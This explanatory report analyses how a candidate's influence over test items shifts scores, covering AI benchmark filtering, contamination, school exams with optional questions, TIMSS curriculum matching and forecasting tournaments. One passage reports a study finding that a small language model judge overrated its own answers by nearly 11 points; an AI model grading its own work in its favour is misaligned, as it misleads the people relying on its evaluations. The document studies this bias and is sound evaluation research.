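# When the people being evaluated help choose the evaluation questions

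## How choosing the questions changes a score

People usually take tests that someone else has written. An examination board sets a paper for pupils, and a research group publishes problems that an AI company runs its model on. But those being tested often have some influence over the questions. Some school examinations let pupils choose which essay questions to answer, forecasting contests commonly let entrants skip questions, and AI companies have paid for, written, screened and withdrawn tasks in tests of their own models. This influence can raise or lower a score, and anyone with the right records can work out by how much.

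In this report, the candidate is the person, team, company or AI model being tested. An item is one question, task or prompt, and the item pool is every item the test could have included. The scored items are the items from the pool that count toward the candidate's score. An item's question author is the person or model that wrote it. The selection effect is the difference between a candidate's score on the scored items and its score on the whole pool.

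### Four points of influence

A candidate, or a close relative such as an earlier model from the same company, can affect the choice of items at four points.

1. It can write items. Authors tend to write about what they know, so the items lean towards the author's strengths. This is hard to measure, because nobody has a list of the items the author might have written instead. The nearest substitute is a comparison with items by other authors.
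2. It can pick items from a pool that someone else wrote, like the student who reads seven essay questions and answers four. Picking helps only as far as the candidate can tell which items it will do well on, and experiments with students show that some choose badly.
3. Its own answers can filter the pool. Builders of AI benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing models) often run existing models on a large pool and throw out whatever those models find easy. The candidate makes no choice here, and its developer may not even know that it took part.
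4. It can drop items, or persuade the organiser to drop them, once the results are known. There may be a good reason, such as a wrong answer key, but whoever proposes the change has already seen which items cost marks.

It is normal for a benchmark to use only some of the available questions. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, audited ten widely used benchmarks for tasks such as search and recommendation, and found that seven left out between 20% and 99.97% of what they could have evaluated. They used fixed rules, such as requiring a scientific paper to have at least six references to others in the collection. Such a rule doesn't depend on how any model performs. The resulting score can be accurate for the items that remain, but it is misleading if readers take it as a score for the whole. If a candidate influences the selection, what is left out may also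 depend on the ability the test is supposed to measure.

### Contamination and biased marking

Contamination can also raise a score, but it does so by improving the candidate's answers and leaves the set of items unchanged. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards (2026)* defines it as the presence of test items, or near duplicates of them, in a model's training data, which can raise measured performance without a matching gain in ability. It can occur on a test that the model's developer had no part in choosing, and helping to choose the items doesn't by itself cause it.

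Contamination and selection also need different remedies. *Benchmark Contamination (2026)* starts from two students who both score 92%, one by reasoning and the other with prior access to the answer key. Keeping the test private defends against the second student, but the paper points out that this closes only one route to an inflated score. If questions were kept or dropped based on a model's earlier answers, keeping the test private doesn't change which questions are on it.

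Biased marking changes the scores that answers receive without changing the questions or the answers. It is a particular concern when a language model is the judge. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models (2026)* measured this bias on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with written marking criteria. Gemma-4B, a small Google model, overrated its own answers by nearly 11 points, while judges from Meta's Llama family did not strongly favor their own answers or those of other Llama models.

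These problems can occur together. If a company writes the questions, trains on them and then grades the answers with its own model, its score has three separate flaws, and correcting one doesn't correct the other two.

### The size of the effect

The arithmetic comes from survey research, where pollsters hear only from the people who choose to respond. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, set out an identity for the gap between the average among respondents and the average in the whole population, a variation on one that Hartley and Ross published in 1954. With items in place of people, it becomes:

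score on kept items = score on the pool + Cov(kept, correct) / share kept

Here "kept" is 1 for an item that counts towards the score and 0 otherwise, and "correct" is 1 if the candidate answers the item correctly and 0 otherwise. The covariance, Cov, measures how much the two vary together across the pool. It equals the share of all items that are both kept and correct, minus the share kept times the share correct. It is zero if the candidate does equally well on the kept items and the others.

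The proof starts from the score on kept items, which is the share of the pool that is both kept and correct, divided by the share kept. Subtracting the score on the pool and putting everything over the share kept gives the covariance as the numerator. The identity is therefore exact, regardless of how the items were selected. Meng's one condition is that the recorded values can be trusted. For a test, this means that an answer recorded as correct has to reflect something the candidate can do. Contamination and biased marking both undermine this, and comparing kept and dropped items can't correct the problem.

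Suppose candidates A and B each answer 60 of 100 items correctly, though not the same 60. A picks 50 items for the test and answers 40 of them correctly, so 40% of the pool is both kept and correct. If A's picks were unrelated to A's correct answers, that figure would be 0.50 × 0.60, or 30%. The covariance is the difference, 0.10. Dividing it by the share kept gives 0.10 / 0.50 = 0.20, which raises A's score from 60% to 80%. B's errors are unrelated to A's picks, so B answers 30 of the same 50 correctly and scores 60%, 20 points below A despite equal ability.

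The covariance becomes negative when a filter keeps items because the candidate failed them. Suppose the filter again keeps 50 of the 100 items but favors those A failed, so that A answers only 20 of the 50 correctly. The covariance is now −0.10 and A scores 40%, although A still answers 60% of the full pool correctly.

| What decided the 50 items | Candidate | Correct on the pool | Correct on the kept 50 | Covariance | Score |
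|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's own picks | A | 60 of 100 | 40 | 0.40 − 0.30 = +0.10 | 80% |
| A's own picks | B | 60 of 100 | 30 | 0.30 − 0.30 = 0 | 60% |
| A filter that leans towards A's failures | A | 60 of 100 | 20 | 0.20 − 0.30 = −0.10 | 40% |

Filters of this kind are common in AI testing. Li proved that when a panel of models votes on which items are hard enough to keep, a model's own vote can never raise its score on the kept items. The points it loses because of its vote are its own-vote penalty. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) found a similar pattern in two sets of questions that people had written to defeat a particular model. Scores fell broadly, and disproportionately for the targeted model.

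A more recent case suggests that a filter can work against one model but not another. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next (2026)* describes a set of legal multiple-choice items, filtered until Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 could pick the right option only 20.4% of the time with the question hidden. OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which took no part in the filtering, picked the right option for 51.5% of the same items, also without the question. GPT-5.6 is the stronger model, so the gap reflects both ability and filtering and doesn't measure either separately. Still, anyone who had tested the items only on Haiku would have concluded that the options didn't reveal the answers.

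Choosing items that are easier or harder for everyone need not change who comes out ahead. If A had picked the 50 items that everyone finds easiest, B's score would have risen too. For two candidates with equal scores on the pool, the gap on the kept items is the difference between their covariances, divided by the share kept. Because of that division, keeping fewer items leaves more room for distortion. If A persuades the organisers to drop five items that it failed, its score rises from 60% to 60 out of 95, or 63.2%. If A could choose any 50 items and knew in advance which ones it would get right, it would score 100%.

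A longer test does not help either. Random error shrinks as the number of items grows, but a selection effect stays the same size if the candidate keeps choosing in the same way. A would still gain 20 points by picking 5,000 items out of 10,000 with the same skill. In an example from polling, Meng used a large survey of the 2016 US presidential election to estimate the correlation between supporting Donald Trump and appearing in the data at about −0.005. Even with a correlation this small, the answers of 2.3 million voters would be about as accurate as those of a random sample of 400.

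Calculating the covariance, however, requires the candidate's answers to the items that did not count. The selection effect can then be found by subtraction. Without those answers, no one can tell from the score alone whether a high score came from ability or from choosing items well.

### Correcting for difficulty with the Rasch model

Examiners have a standard tool for comparing candidates who answered different items. The Rasch model, named after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch, gives each candidate an ability and each item a difficulty on the same scale. The chance of a correct answer then depends only on the difference between them:

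chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

Pena, Costa and Oliveira (2018), in *A new item response theory model to adjust data allowing examinee choice*, call this model the simplest and most widely used in item response theory. Researchers now apply the theory to AI too, and *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading (2026)* uses it for language models that mark short answers.

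When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. A candidate of ability 1 has a chance of 1 / (1 + e^−1), or 73%, on items of difficulty 0, and 27% on items of difficulty 2. If the difficulties are known, solving the formula for ability gives 1 from either score, even though the two raw scores look like those of different candidates.

That correction removes differences in difficulty that are the same for everybody, but it cannot remove the advantage of knowing one's own strengths. If all 100 items in the example of A and B have difficulty 0, A's 80% on its own picks converts to an ability of 1.39, and B's 60% to 0.41. The kept items are no easier than the rest of the pool, so there is no difference in difficulty to correct, and A's skill in picking items still raises its ability estimate.

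*Item Response Theory Models Applied to Data Allowing Examinee Choice* (Bradlow and Thomas, 1998) shows that, apart from extraordinary cases, the standard methods stay valid only if two conditions hold. Given the recorded answers, a candidate's choice of items must not depend on how the candidate would have answered the omitted items, or on the candidate's ability. Pena and colleagues put this more plainly, saying that candidates must be unable to tell which items they would get right, and that strong and weak candidates must not generally lean towards harder or easier ones.

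The reason an answer is missing therefore matters. *Missing Responses and IRT Ability Estimation* (Mislevy and Wu, 1996) examines whether analysts can ignore the common reasons, including different test forms, time limits, skipped items and free choice. An adaptive test, in which a computer sets harder items after correct answers, can meet the conditions for ignoring missing answers even though every candidate gets different questions, because the computer chooses items using only the answers already recorded. Free choice does not meet those conditions when students pick questions by looking for familiar topics.

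Pena and colleagues simulated 1,000 examinees who each chose 20 items out of 50. When the examinees chose at random, the Rasch model recovered the difficulties well. When they favoured items below their own ability level, as if they had a rough sense of what was easy, the estimates became less reliable, especially for hard items, but most of the 95% intervals still contained the true difficulty. The estimates were much worse when the examinees favoured items that they would in fact answer correctly. With a preference of ten to one, the model estimated the items to be far easier than they were, and none of its intervals contained the true difficulty.

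In simulations, adding two items that everyone had to answer and using a modified model corrected the shift. But Pena and colleagues cite Bradlow and Thomas's warning that little is known about how badly real examinees break the conditions.

Wainer and Thissen (1994), in *On Examinee Choice in Educational Testing*, called examinee choice "anathema to standardized testing" unless whatever drives the choice is irrelevant to what is being tested. They thought examiners could still build choice into a test, but only with extra work, including collecting answers from an unselected group of fully motivated examinees.

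### Why some influence is worth having

However, letting examinees choose questions has some practical benefits. Pena and colleagues cite studies in which choice made students more motivated and engaged. They also think it could save money on trying out new items, because one sitting can cover more items if each examinee answers a chosen part of a larger set. This depends on someone solving the statistical problem. In 2010 the Brazilian government spent about $3.5 million on trying out items for a national examination, and its item bank held roughly 6,000 items when the ideal was 15,000 to 20,000.

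For expert-level tests, the stronger argument is accuracy, because candidates may know the field as well as the question writers do and they work through every item. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from theoretical physicists and ran AI agents on them. After the final runs, an automated analysis of the agents' answers found two problems that did not fully specify which conventions to use, and the grading key allows for the conventions the agents chose. If a strict rule barred candidates' answers from affecting the key, an agent could lose marks for a reasonable reading of an unclear question.

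Filters that keep the questions models fail make faulty questions more of a problem, because even a very able model will usually fail a question whose answer key is wrong. Phang and colleagues found that the filter they studied selected a disproportionate number of examples whose labels human annotators disagreed about. Chandra and colleagues avoided this problem. They wanted a representative set, so they did not reject problems merely because an AI agent could solve them.

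Corrections prompted by a candidate's results are biased in the candidate's favour, because people recheck the answers that lost marks but not the wrong answers that happen to match a faulty key. Such matches are probably rare in the physics problems, where the answers are hard to guess. On a four-option multiple-choice test they would be fairly common, so an organiser would also need to recheck a sample of the answers marked right.

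## School examinations in which students or countries choose the items

Examiners have let students choose their questions since at least 1858, when Oxford set far more questions than it expected any one candidate to answer. The aim was partly to leave candidates "the least occasion for subsequent complaint", according to a record quoted in *Examining the Impact of Examinee-Selected Constructed Response Items* (Patterson, 2013), a doctoral dissertation that reviews the research on choice. The practice survives mostly in essay papers and long science problems. In the United States, pupils answered three of five problems on an older version of the Advanced Placement (AP) Chemistry examination, which follows a college-level course.

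Researchers have had to run experiments to measure the selection effect, because the records of an examination like this don't show how a student would have done on the other two problems. In some experiments, students say which items they would choose and then answer all of them. In others, only a random group of students is given a choice.

### Choosing first and answering everything

The best-known experiment is by Wang, Wainer and Thissen (1993), in *On the Viability of Some Untestable Assumptions in Equating Exams*. They gave 20 multiple-choice chemistry items to 213 high school students who took the AP examination. In each of three pairs of items, the students marked the one they would rather answer, but then had to answer both.

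In one pair, item 12 was much harder than item 11, judging by an earlier sitting in which students had no choice. Only 20% of the students preferred item 12. According to Pena and colleagues, these students did far better on item 11, so their choice would have lowered their marks. The students who preferred item 11 did better than them on both items.

If only the chosen item in this pair had counted, the stronger students would have been marked on the easy item and the weaker students on the hard one, making the gap between the two groups wider than on either item alone. The evidence is thin, though, because a fifth of 213 is only about 43 students. Patterson adds that the experiment can't show why these students chose as they did. They may have misjudged the item or their own ability, or chosen for reasons unrelated to marks.

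Students chose better in an essay experiment that Patterson also reviews. Bridgeman, Morgan and Wang (1997) showed each participant two of four topics, asked them to pick the one they were best prepared to answer thoroughly, and had them write on both. Depending on the topic they preferred, between 61% and 92% got their higher mark on the essay they had picked, compared with about 50% expected from guessing. Most of these students would therefore have gained from a choice, but nearly four in ten of those who preferred one particular topic would not have.

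The instruction to think about preparation may have mattered. Bauerlein (2012), reviewing Howard Wainer's book *Uneducated Guesses*, quotes its finding that the more examinees liked a topic, the lower they scored on their essay about it. Students who pick a topic because it interests them are not trying to predict their marks, so there is no reason to expect the choice to raise them.

### How much students gain when only the chosen items count

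The best evidence on the size of the gain comes from the GRE General Test, which American universities use in graduate admissions. Powers and Bennett (1998), in *Effects of Examinee Choice on a Test of Divergent Thinking*, added an experimental section in which examinees had to think of possible explanations for a given situation. They distributed four forms at random. Two forms had only set prompts, while the other two had two set prompts and a third that examinees picked from three options.

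Patterson reports that people scored 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations higher on a prompt when they had chosen it than when they had to answer it. If scores follow a normal curve, that difference would lift an average examinee to between the 54th and 58th percentile on that prompt. Some of it may reflect who chose which prompt, since Powers and Bennett found that people who chose different prompts differed in ability, sex, ethnic group and undergraduate major.

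Other experiments with a comparison group found small gains or none. In a Canadian test of academic English, students who could choose their topic scored slightly higher than students who were assigned the same topic. In Georgia's state writing test, students who chose between two topics did no better than those who had no choice, and some did worse. Patterson suggests several possible reasons, including that the Georgia topics were equally hard and that having to choose made students anxious.

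A larger share of students improves when they can discard their weak answers. Morse (1988) let undergraduates choose at least a minimum number of items to answer from a larger set, and 89% of them scored higher when only the chosen items counted. This figure does not measure how much their scores rose.

In a later experiment, 80 undergraduates sat five multiple-choice exams of 75 questions each and could strike out up to five questions per exam before seeing their results. This put a clear limit on how much a score could rise. A student with 60 right answers, for example, would score 80%. Striking out five questions at random would remove four right answers and one wrong one on average, leaving the score at 80%. Striking out five wrong answers would raise it to 60 out of 70, or 86%, the most that student could reach. On each exam, between 82% and 94% of the students improved their score.

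The students also got better at choosing which answers to strike out. The share of struck-out answers that were wrong rose over the semester, during which the students saw after each exam which omissions had helped them. Judging a few shaky answers after writing them is probably easier than judging two questions before attempting either, which may be why these students chose so much better than the fifth who preferred item 12 in the chemistry experiment. But the option also altered the balance of textbook chapters covered on three of the five exams.

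Students can choose most easily when they already know their marks. Bowdoin College, in Maine, lets applicants decide whether to submit their scores on the SAT, a standard admissions test. Those who withheld their scores had averaged 120 points less than those who submitted them, according to Bauerlein. They also earned first-year grades 0.2 points lower, so the withheld scores would have helped predict how they would do. The college benefited too, because the average score it could report went up.

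### Why examiners cannot simply equate the scores

The usual response to unequal questions is equating, which adjusts scores so that students who answered different questions can be compared fairly. When students choose their questions, equating has a problem that more data of the same kind can't solve.

When students choose their questions, an ordinary examination can't show whether the questions are equally hard, because it doesn't collect answers to the ones each student didn't choose. Suppose 80% of the students who choose question X get it right, and 40% of those who choose question Y. If the two groups are equally able, Y is harder and the students who chose it deserve extra credit. But if 40% of the students who chose Y would also have got X right, and 80% of those who chose X would have got Y right, the questions are equally hard and extra credit would be unfair to everyone else.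 The recorded answers are the same in both cases.

Wang and colleagues concluded that a test offering a choice of questions can be fair only if nobody needs the choice. Patterson sets out an argument by Wainer and Thissen that explains why. If two questions measure the same ability, a student can do much better on one only because it is easier. Equating the scores for difficulty removes that advantage, so the choice makes no difference. If the questions measure different abilities, such as knowledge of the American Civil War and of the civil rights movement, the choice does matter to the student, but the scores measure different things and no adjustment can put them on one scale.

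Patterson thinks this is too pessimistic for subjects where the topic is mainly a means of testing a skill. With a common marking scheme and carefully specified difficulty, two history essays about different wars could measure the same skill in building an argument. That seems right, but an examiner would still need evidence that the two essays were equally hard.

Compulsory questions help, because they show how able each group is in general. Whether they help enough depends on the condition that Bradlow and Thomas set out for valid inference, which in words and symbols is:

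P(choices | recorded answers, missing answers, abilities, difficulties) = P(choices | recorded answers)

The missing answers are the ones students would have given to the items they skipped. When the equation holds, the choices carry no further information about ability or difficulty, so an analyst can fit a standard model, such as the Rasch model, to the recorded answers alone. Pena and colleagues take the chemistry experiment as evidence that the equation does not hold in practice.

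Bradlow and Thomas also simulated 5,000 examinees who answered 50 compulsory items and chose one item from each of 75 pairs. When the choices depended on how examinees would have answered the items they skipped, the model underestimated difficulty even for the compulsory items, and by a wider margin for the optional ones.

They then made the choices depend on ability. Examinees of above-average ability took the easier item of a pair 95% of the time, and those below average took the harder one just as often. Hard items looked harder than they were, because mostly weak examinees had answered them, and easy items looked too easy. Patterson fairly objects that weak students are more likely to be unable to tell the items apart than to prefer the hard ones. But the estimates for both tasks and markers still went seriously wrong in Patterson's own simulation of marked essays, where examinees above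 a certain ability picked the easier task and the others could not tell which it was.

Strong students do not always choose the easier item. Fitzpatrick and Yen (1995) studied a school assessment in Maryland and found that in grades 3 and 5, the pupils who chose the easiest items tended to have below-average overall scores, the reverse of the chemistry result. They found no clear pattern in grade 8. A correction developed for one examination could therefore make the scores on another less fair.

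Gee (1987) found that students did better on average when they wrote on less popular topics, and thought that markers had grown tired of the popular ones and marked them more harshly. If so, the most popular topic can be the worst one to pick, and students have no way of knowing this during the examination.

On the Oregon state assessment, students chose one of two long problems. Linn, Betebenner and Wheeler (1998), in *Problem Choice by Test Takers*, found that one problem was more popular and that scores differed according to the choice. They thought choice could be justified, but that the state would need some form of equating before basing important decisions about students on the results.

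### Models that include the choice

Since leaving out the choices causes bias, statisticians have tried to put them in. The simplest extension of the Rasch model, which Pena and colleagues describe, gives each student a second number, a choice effect, alongside ability:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability + choice effect − difficulty))

A student who is good at choosing items has a positive choice effect, which the model can subtract before comparing abilities. The model gave better results than the standard one in some simulations. However, its developers accept that its results aren't valid when Bradlow and Thomas's condition fails in the ways they simulated, which are the cases where an examiner would most want to use it.

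Liu and Wang's model also estimates how likely each student is to pick each possible combination of items. This works only when the list of items is short. In the old chemistry paper, students chose three problems out of five, which gives 10 combinations. The model needs two parameters for each combination and at least ten students for each parameter, so 200 students would be enough. If students choose 20 items out of 50, there are about 47 trillion combinations, and the model would need more than 900 trillion students.

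Pena and colleagues avoid counting combinations by recording how often students choose each pair of items together. They use these counts to help estimate difficulty, assuming that items students choose often tend to be easier, and can also use them to test whether the choices look random. In their simulations, the counts were more useful for estimating difficulty the further the choices were from random. But the simulated students chose items by difficulty or by whether they would answer them correctly. If real students choose the essay topics they like best, the model could underestimate the difficulty of popular topics.

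For now, the most dependable remedy is to have a sample of students state their choice and then answer every question, as in the chemistry experiment. This takes a lot of time when the questions require long essays, and students may not try their hardest on answers that don't count.

### When choice is worth the trouble

The main argument for choice is that schools teach different things. A history course covers more than a three-hour paper can test, and teachers spend longer on the periods that they know well or that interest their students. When a paper has no options, students do better if their teacher happened to cover the right period. Linn and colleagues argue that choice can make scores more valid by removing a source of differences unrelated to historical skill. Choice also gives teachers more freedom to follow their own interests, and it may increase students' motivation.

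Some statistical evidence supports this. In the GRE experiment, answers were somewhat more consistent with one another on forms that offered a choice. In Georgia, the gap between Black and White students was 0.04 to 0.08 standard deviations smaller when students chose their topic, although the GRE results on group differences were inconclusive.

The argument depends on what the examination is for. If it is meant to test whether a student can weigh historical evidence, the choice of period matters little. But if a medical licensing test is meant to show that a doctor can both stitch a wound and draw blood, to use Patterson's example, letting candidates do only one would defeat the purpose. Many school subjects fall in between. A chemistry examination, for instance, is supposed to test both chemical reasoning and whether the student has learned the course.

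Optional questions have a long history in the UK, where a review of the practice recommended avoiding them unless there is a very good reason to allow choice. The review used marks for individual questions, which on-screen marking has made available. It also noted that an unequal pair of questions affects a student's overall grade less when the paper is only one part of the qualification. Avoiding choice seems the right default for an examination that decides university places, because the measured gains are small and hard to correct for. The case for avoiding it is weaker for a classroom essay, where an error of a few marks does little harm and interest in the topic matters more.

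### Countries choosing items in TIMSS

Uneven teaching is also a problem in tests that compare countries. The Trends in International Mathematics and Science Study (TIMSS) tests pupils in the fourth and eighth grades, and some of its items cover topics that a given country teaches later or not at all. After each round, the organisers therefore run a Test-Curriculum Matching Analysis. National coordinators mark the items that belong to their own curriculum for that grade, and the organisers rescore every country on each country's selection.

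Unlike an ordinary examination with a choice of questions, TIMSS gives researchers each country's score both on the items it selected and on the items every other country selected. In the 2023 results (TIMSS, 2024), the choice of items had by far the largest effects in fourth-grade science, where Singapore marked only 41 of the 173 items as part of its curriculum and Japan only 40.

| Country | All 173 items | Singapore's 41 | Korea's 79 | Japan's 40 |
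|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 607 | 681 | 617 | 646 |
| South Korea | 583 | 602 | 605 | 607 |
| Chinese Taipei | 573 | 591 | 585 | 610 |
| Japan | 555 | 586 | 573 | 585 |
| Hungary | 524 | 540 | 536 | 531 |
| Denmark | 522 | 518 | 525 | 517 |
| International average | 505 | 520 | 512 | 519 |

On the items it selected, Singapore scores 681, which is 74 points higher than on the whole test. That gain is as large as the whole-test gap between Singapore and Sweden, which placed 13th. The international average rises by 15 points on the same items, so the average country shares about a fifth of Singapore's gain. Singapore's lead over South Korea grows from 24 points on the whole test to 79 on Singapore's selection.

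Its rank doesn't change because it was already first. Japan gains 30 points on the items it chose but climbs only from sixth to fifth, partly because its rivals also do well on them. Singapore gains 39 points on Japan's items, more than Japan does.

Further down the table, one country's selection can considerably affect another country's position. Denmark ranks 22nd of 51 countries in science on the full test and 30th on Singapore's items. This drop is too large to be just sampling error, which often accounts for small differences between the many countries with similar scores in the middle of the table. Hungary and Denmark are 2 points apart on the full test and 22 points apart on Singapore's items, where each score has a standard error of about 3.

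Fourth-grade science had unusually large gains, however. In fourth-grade mathematics, every country judged more than half the items to be relevant, and most scored within 1 or 2 points of their score on all 183 items when only their own items were counted. The largest gains were 9 points for Australia and 8 for Japan. Japan's gain moves it from fifth to third, a bigger change in rank than its 30-point gain in science produces, but the countries it overtakes have such similar scores that the new order could easily be due to chance. In the eighth grade, the largest gains were 8 points in mathematics, for Morocco, and 19 in science, for Japan.

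TIMSS concludes that the selection of items mostly has little effect on countries' relative performance. One reason it gives is that items a country leaves out as too difficult tend to be difficult elsewhere too, so dropping them also raises other countries' scores. That is a reasonable summary of the rankings, but the rankings don't show the 74-point difference between Singapore's two scores. The 681 is a better guide to how well its pupils have learned what they were taught, and the 607 to how much they know of the science that TIMSS set out to cover.

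The national coordinators had little reason to choose strategically, since the official results use all the items regardless of which ones they mark. They were also asked which items cover material their schools teach, not which ones their pupils would get right. A country choosing items to raise its score could probably gain more than these figures suggest. The analysis also can't measure the influence that participating countries have earlier, when their representatives help develop the items and approve the final test. If a country teaches a topic that the test leaves out, rescoring the existing items won't show how much the omission lowered its score.

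## Forecasting tournaments in which forecasters choose or write the questions

In a forecasting tournament, people give probabilities for future events, such as a 70% chance that a government will fall by June, and the organisers score these forecasts once the outcomes are clear. Entrants can often skip questions, and some websites let them write questions too. Forecasters can tell which questions will earn them a good score more easily than a student can tell which essay topic will earn a better mark, because a forecaster will probably score well on an event they think is almost certain, even if everyone else finds it just as easy to predict.

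### What the Brier score rewards

The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Some tournaments double these numbers, so scores run from 0 to 2, but the scores below are on the 0 to 1 scale unless noted otherwise.

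The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters can expect their best score on a question by stating the probability they really believe. To see why, suppose that an event has a true chance p and a forecaster gives it the probability q. Aldous (2021), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, splits the score that the forecaster can expect into two parts:

expected score = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

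The second part is the forecaster's error, which is zero when q equals p. If the true chance is 70%, an honest and well-informed forecaster expects a score of 0.21. Forecasting either 90% or 50% instead adds 0.04 to that.

The first part, which Aldous calls "irreducible randomness", is included in even a perfect forecaster's score. It is 0.25 for an event as uncertain as a coin toss and falls towards zero as the outcome becomes more certain. Forecasters can change it only by choosing different questions.

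Two forecasters can both be perfectly calibrated, meaning that events happen exactly as often as they say, and still get very different scores. Anna answers 100 questions about events with a 95% chance. On average, 95 of the events happen, and her forecasts for those score 0.0025 each. Her forecasts for the other five score 0.9025 each, so her average score is 0.0475. Ben answers 100 questions about events with a 70% chance and averages 0.21. Both of them know the exact odds, so Ben's score is more than four times as high as Anna's entirely because of the questions he answered.

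A third forecaster, Carl, answers the same questions as Anna but gives every event only a 55% chance. His forecasts are off by 40 percentage points, but his expected score is 0.0475 + 0.16, or 0.2075, which is slightly better than Ben's.

Comparing Anna with Carl is still fair, because p(1 − p) is the same for both on every question and cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, leaving the difference in their errors. When two people answer different questions, these terms don't cancel, so the difference in their scores is partly a difference in how uncertain their questions were.

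The same formula can be used to calculate how much a forecaster gains by choosing questions. Aldous simulates a tournament of 100 questions, with true chances spread evenly from 5% to 95%. A perfect forecaster who answers them all can expect to average 0.1675. One who answers only the 20 questions with a true chance of 5% or 95% can expect 0.0475, an improvement of 0.12 that requires no extra skill. An error of 20 percentage points on every question would add only 0.04 to a forecaster's expected score.

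### When it pays to skip a question

Sempere and Lawsen (2021) prove in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that a forecaster who wants a low average Brier score should sometimes skip a question even when they know its exact probability. If their average so far is p(1 − p), answering any question with a true probability between p and 1 − p will raise it in expectation. A forecaster with an average of 0.21 should therefore avoid questions with probabilities between 30% and 70%, while one with an average of 0.0475 should avoid those between 5% and 95%. Forecasters with better averages have fewer questions worth answering.

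Skipping a question is sometimes better whatever the outcome. If Anna's average is 0.0475, any forecast between about 22% and 78% will worsen it by raising it, even if the event goes the way the forecast leaned.

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has long studied forecasting tournaments, advises forecasters to concentrate on questions where hard work is likely to improve their forecasts. This is sensible for someone with limited time, but Sempere and Lawsen point out that the people who commission forecasts need answers to particular questions and don't benefit from a forecaster's skill at finding easier ones.

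It is less clear that ordinary forecasters take much advantage of this opportunity. *Effects of Choice Restriction on Accuracy and User Experience* (2021) describes two experiments with novices recruited online. The researchers adapted 25 questions from a tournament run by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. They paid each participant $8 and offered the most accurate 10% a share of $500.

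In one experiment, 270 people each forecast three questions from a random menu of 3, 5, 10, 15 or 25. Those with a menu of three had no choice. People with larger menus tended to say they knew more about their topics beforehand, but the researchers found no difference in accuracy. In the other experiment, all 307 people received the three questions they most wanted to answer, but the researchers told some that the selection was random. Believing they had a choice made no detectable difference to their accuracy either.

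These results rule out a large effect among beginners but not a small one. With only three questions per person, scores depended heavily on luck, and the menu experiment was too small to reliably detect anything less than a medium-sized effect. Participants could have improved their scores by picking the questions with the most predictable answers, but apparently few did. They had no running average to protect, and may have picked topics that interested them, as students often do.

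Choice does seem to help in quizzes. The same paper cites an experiment in which groups answered general-knowledge questions more accurately when people could choose which ones to answer. Those people only had to recognise what they already knew, whereas forecasters have to judge which future events they are good at predicting, and novices have had little feedback on that.

However, people with different levels of skill do choose differently. In *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment*, Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues (2017) asked whether a forecaster's choice of questions gives information about ability that the forecasts don't. They added data on which questions each person had answered to a statistical model of forecasting skill, and compared this extended model with a simpler one. Good forecasters tended to answer more questions than bad ones, and the extended model could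 use this to estimate ability better.

This finding goes against the worry that top-ranked forecasters got there by answering a few safe questions. But it concerns how many questions people answered, and someone can answer many questions while still avoiding the most uncertain ones. It is also a correlation, and more committed forecasters may both answer more questions and research each one better.

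The questions that forecasters skip can also indicate their skill. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023), a review of ways to identify skilled forecasters, lists a measure of how often people skip impossible questions, which have no correct answer. Skipping these questions shows good judgment, but a rule that treated every missing forecast as a failure would penalise it.

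### Scoring forecasters against the crowd

The most common correction is to compare each forecast with what other people said about the same question. In its simplest form, the relative score is the forecaster's Brier score minus the Brier score of the crowd's forecast. If the crowd gives the event a probability c, the p(1 − p) terms cancel and leave:

expected relative score = (q − p)² − (c − p)²

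Negative scores are good. The table shows the scores of the three forecasters above, assuming the crowd gives the 95% events a 93% chance and the 70% events a 50% chance.

| Forecaster | True chance | Own forecast | Crowd's forecast | Expected Brier score | Expected relative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 95% | 95% | 93% | 0.0475 | −0.0004 |
| Ben | 70% | 70% | 50% | 0.2100 | −0.0400 |
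| Carl | 95% | 55% | 93% | 0.2075 | +0.1596 |

Relative scoring correctly puts Carl last, but it also puts Ben well ahead of Anna, who is just as good. Ben gains because the crowd was badly wrong about the 70% events, while Anna chose questions on which the crowd was already almost right. Relative scoring therefore shifts the advantage from forecasters who choose predictable events to those who choose events the crowd forecasts badly.

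Sempere and Lawsen prove that forecasters with a good average relative score should skip some questions even when they know the exact odds. Suppose the crowd gives an event a 5% chance and a forecaster knows it won't happen. Answering 0% earns a relative score of −0.0025, where lower is better. Sempere and Lawsen observe that good forecasters tend to have relative scores of −0.05 or lower, so this correct answer would make such a forecaster's average worse.

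They do not think this is always a problem, since it may lead forecasters to the questions where they can help most. That seems right if the aim is to improve the crowd's forecast, because Ben contributed more to it than Anna. But if the aim is to identify the better forecaster, for a job or a prize, relative scores are misleading unless everyone answers the same questions.

A platform can add up relative scores instead of averaging them, as CSET-Foretell, a site for forecasting technology and security, did. Forecasters then have a reason to answer any question on which they expect even a small gain. But they can also gain on questions they know nothing about by copying the average forecast. Suppose two people forecast 20% and 60%, a third copies their average of 40%, and forecasts are scored by squared error, so lower is better. If the event doesn't happen, the first two score 0.04 and 0.36,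 an average of 0.20, and the copier scores 0.16. If it does happen, they average 0.40 and the copier scores 0.36. The copier beats their average score by 0.04 either way.

Sempere and Lawsen prove that this holds whenever the comparison is with the average of other people's scores and those people disagree. In 2021, the popular forecasting site Metaculus used a points system that also favoured answering as many questions as possible. One of the pair, then among the site's top 50 forecasters, thought somebody could reach the top 100 within a few months just by copying the community's forecast. Copied forecasts also make the crowd slower to react to news, because the people who submit them rarely update them.

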